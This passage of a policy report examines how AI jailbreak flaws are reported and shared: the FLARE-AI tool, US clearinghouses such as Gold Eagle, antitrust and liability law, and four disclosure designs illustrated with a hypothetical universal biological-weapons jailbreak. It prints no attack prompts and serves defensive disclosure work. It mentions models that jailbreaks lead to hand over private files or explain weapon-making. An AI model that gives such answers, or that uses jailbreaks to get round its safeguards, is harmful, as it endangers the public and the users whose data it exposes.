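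FLARE-AI removes the duplicated paperwork, but the finder still has to work out which developers' models have the flaw. Somebody who tried a jailbreak only on ChatGPT would have to think of adding Google as a recipient. The tool also does not negotiate an embargo. If a finder sends an unfixed jailbreak to twenty recipients, all twenty have it before any has agreed to a publication date, unless a coordinator such as CERT/CC is already handling the disclosure.

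Recipients of flaw reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know whether the finder has gone public or is about to, because that affects how urgently they must act. Of the existing reporting forms, only CERT/CC's and Google's include this question.

The tool's design also reflects whom the researchers consulted. The nine developer employees they consulted worked at Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Hugging Face, Meta, NVIDIA and OpenAI, none of which is Chinese. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that most of the organisations were North American or European, and that small developers may find it harder to connect to the system.

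### What the US government has set up

The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or AI-ISAC. An ISAC is a membership body through which organisations in one industry warn each other about threats. The plan made the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and the White House's cyber office responsible for creating the AI-ISAC, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

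In February 2026 Nick Andersen of CISA described the project to create an AI information-sharing centre as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). In *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, the IT-ISAC argues for using existing centres. As one of those centres it would benefit, but its members would not have to build trust from nothing. The plan's main aim was to warn critical infrastructure operators, such as hospitals and utilities, about AI threats. Passing jailbreaks between rival developers would be an additional task.

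The clearinghouse that President Trump ordered on 2 June 2026 has made more progress. Section 2(d) of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury 30 days to form it with other agencies and volunteers from industry. The clearinghouse is to coordinate scanning for "software vulnerabilities", find and confirm them, and organise repairs and the distribution of patches. The text does not mention jailbreaks or any other model flaw. It treats AI as a tool for finding flaws in other software, as the CVE pilot for AI companies does.

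Section 3 of the order sets up classified tests of models' hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement under which the government can have a model for up to 30 days before its developer releases it to other trusted partners. Testers might well find jailbreaks in that time, but the section creates no procedure for telling rival developers.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) notes that reporting to it is voluntary and that the Treasury's statements suggest an early focus on banks. At the launch, officials had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

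Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC, helped to build the part of Gold Eagle that receives reports, The Record reported. Gold Eagle also works inside VINCE, the online platform that CISA already uses for coordinated disclosure, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight* explains that anyone can submit a flaw through VINCE, and can either stay anonymous or join the discussion with vendors. A jailbreak report could therefore arrive on the same platform, but the order does not commit Gold Eagle to acting on it.

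On 4 October Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. CISA, the agency with the most experience of relaying warnings, had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). In November a federal AI task force, apparently the same one, discussed standards for AI developers and ways to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026), which relayed a Reuters story. These reports would come from victims, so they would reveal a jailbreak only if someone traced the attack back to the model.

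### Antitrust and liability

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, so companies need to be careful when they exchange confidential technical information and settle on common dates. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat with each other or with the government.

Paul chairs the committee responsible for the law and has blocked a long-term renewal. He wants an amendment to stop officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The law lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it for short periods. The current extension runs until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Banks, utilities and other industries have asked Congress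 to extend it through 2035.

The lapse of the 2015 law does not seem to have stopped existing exchanges. When it expired, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not say whether they would, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of security companies that exchange threat information, told Roll Call that he had not seen much change, but that the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share. An exchange of model flaws that included new companies would have the same problem. CNAS (2026) notes that the government's plans for sharing AI threats rely heavily on the 2015 law.

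It is also unclear whether the law covers all jailbreaks. Its definition of a threat indicator includes a method of defeating a security control, but it defines such controls as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information systems. A jailbreak that makes an agent hand over private files easily fits, but one that only gets a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon may not, for much the same reason that CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) can decline to number it. Daniel thinks the existing definitions arguably cover much of what AI companies need to share, but would like Congress to add AI-specific ones.

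The Forum has built its own legal arrangements to protect members' intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, so its members don't depend entirely on Congress. But a private agreement can't give them the immunity that a statute can. An older arrangement protected joint discussions between several companies and the government, but FDD reported in February that companies did not yet know whether its replacement, ANCHOR, would do the same.

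Sharing can create another kind of legal risk, because a report is a record that the company knew about a flaw. A lawyer warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by sending vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle (Pape, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, 2026). The law firm Wiley Rein advises companies to check whether the 2015 law covers what they plan to share, and to look for protection in Gold Eagle's terms if it doesn't (*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, 2026). The law protects the act of sharing, but it would not stop a victim from suing a developer that knew about a jailbreak and failed to fix it.

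Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that this fear gives developers a reason to leave jailbreak reports unanswered. They cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in favor of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm involving advanced AI, as evidence that developers worry about liability. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI later withdrew its support. The episode shows that OpenAI cared about lawsuits, but not that any company ignored a report because of them.

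Researchers have fewer protections than companies. Trying to get harmful answers breaks most developers' usage policies. Companies often promise not to pursue people who test their security in good faith, but those promises may not cover jailbreaks if the company's security programme excludes them. When a flaw involves child sexual abuse material, even keeping the evidence can be a crime, so FLARE-AI does not accept the report and refers the finder to the proper authorities. The June executive order also directs prosecutors to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. That section is aimed at criminals, but it does not mention good-faith research.

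### A proposal for repairing jailbreak disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make four changes immediately:

- **Narrower confidentiality agreements.** Researchers would keep full prompts and harmful answers private, but could tell governments and other affected developers.
- **Published grading criteria.** An independent expert would hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often this happened.
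- **Permanent reporting channels.** These would stay open all year and cover every serious kind of harm, unlike bounties that last a month or two and concern one product.
- **Regular sharing between companies.** Developers would use the Forum's exchange for jailbreak data and successful defences, and publish how much they use it.

A longer-term proposal is an independent clearinghouse that any researcher could use after an identity check. It would grade each reported jailbreak by a common standard, then notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. Afterwards it would help the finder publish, pay a bounty funded by the developers, and release figures on how many jailbreaks each model has and how long repairs take.

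Their evidence comes mostly from their own experience, such as FAR.AI's dealings with developers that don't guarantee they will act on a finding. Readers can check that many companies have no proper reporting channel, but the claims about how developers treat the reports they receive rest on a few cases. FAR.AI might also gain work from a larger market for independent testing.

Part of their argument is that finders turn elsewhere when the official route is unattractive. Some post jailbreaks on social media, and Anthropic has warned that others might sell them. When OpenAI announced a bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, commenters on the forum Hacker News objected to the confidentiality terms, and one with relevant skills was reluctant to sign. A few comments don't show how many capable people stay away, and a company can't count people who never send it reports.

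The proposal does not specify which governments the clearinghouse should notify. If it sent every serious jailbreak to US agencies, Chinese developers would have an obvious reason not to cooperate. If it told the governments of all the affected companies, American developers might refuse to cooperate. The clearinghouse would also depend on the companies it grades, since they would pay the bounties and help write the standard.

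### Four ways to carry the same warning

Developers could share model flaws through a clearinghouse, a public record like a CVE entry, a members-only exchange like the Forum's, or a law that makes companies report flaws to a government, which then warns the other companies.

| Design | Speed | Reach | Secrecy before a fix | Incentive to report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Slow if it waits for repairs | Everyone, including small developers | None if it appears early | Credit for the finder, but embarrassment for the company |
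| Members-only exchange | Could take hours | Members only | Strongest | Members get warnings in return, but outsiders get nothing |
| Mandatory government relay | Depends on the legal deadline | Companies under that government's authority | Depends on how well officials protect it | A legal duty, which may discourage companies from looking |
| Independent clearinghouse | Slower, because it checks reports first | Any developer willing to cooperate | Weakens as it tells more companies | Credit and payment for the finder |

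Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for questions about biological weapons. It works on two Forum members' chatbots, on Grok, and on a Chinese open-weight model that 40 small companies have built into their products.

The Forum's exchange could warn its members within a day, but only after one of them had received the report and decided to share it. Sharing reveals a weakness in the member's own model and may help a rival fix the same one. Companies with strong safeguards would probably contribute more useful reports than they got back. SpaceXAI, the Chinese developer and the 40 small companies would get no warning.

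A public record would reach all the small companies, but it would also reach attackers. If it omitted the prompt that triggers the flaw, the companies would know they had a problem but could not easily test for it. They could still add a classifier, switch models or ask their supplier what to do.

A government relay would not need the companies' goodwill. But a duty to report jailbreaks, like the EU's 24-hour rule for exploited flaws, would need a definition of which ones count. It would also bind only companies, and in this case an independent researcher made the discovery. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would rather avoid new duties, warns that very short deadlines produce unreliable reports, and that companies will share less voluntarily if taking part in an exchange triggers a duty to report. The second warning has some merit, because a company that must report every jailbreak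 it knows about has less reason to look for them.

The clearinghouse could test the jailbreak on leading models itself and warn only the four developers whose models have the flaw. Five parties would then know, including the clearinghouse. If each has a 2% chance of leaking, the risk of at least one leak is about 10%. Telling the 40 small companies too would raise it to about 60%. The clearinghouse would therefore do better to wait until the four developers had improved their safeguards, then publish a note for everyone else with the affected versions, the kind of attack and the recommended remedy, but not the prompt.

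That approach combines the clearinghouse with a public record. The Forum's exchange would still be useful for sharing classifier training data, which a small group of engineers can do faster than a public body. A legal duty to report might be worth adding for jailbreaks that attackers are already using, since secrecy offers little protection by then and a company may be tempted to keep quiet.

CERT/CC already acts as a kind of clearinghouse, and FLARE-AI gives it a simpler way to receive reports. CERT/CC would need staff and permission to test models on a large scale, and an agreed standard for severity. A clearinghouse that ran the tests itself could fill in entries like those marked "Unknown" in CERT/CC's April 2025 note without waiting for the companies to reply.
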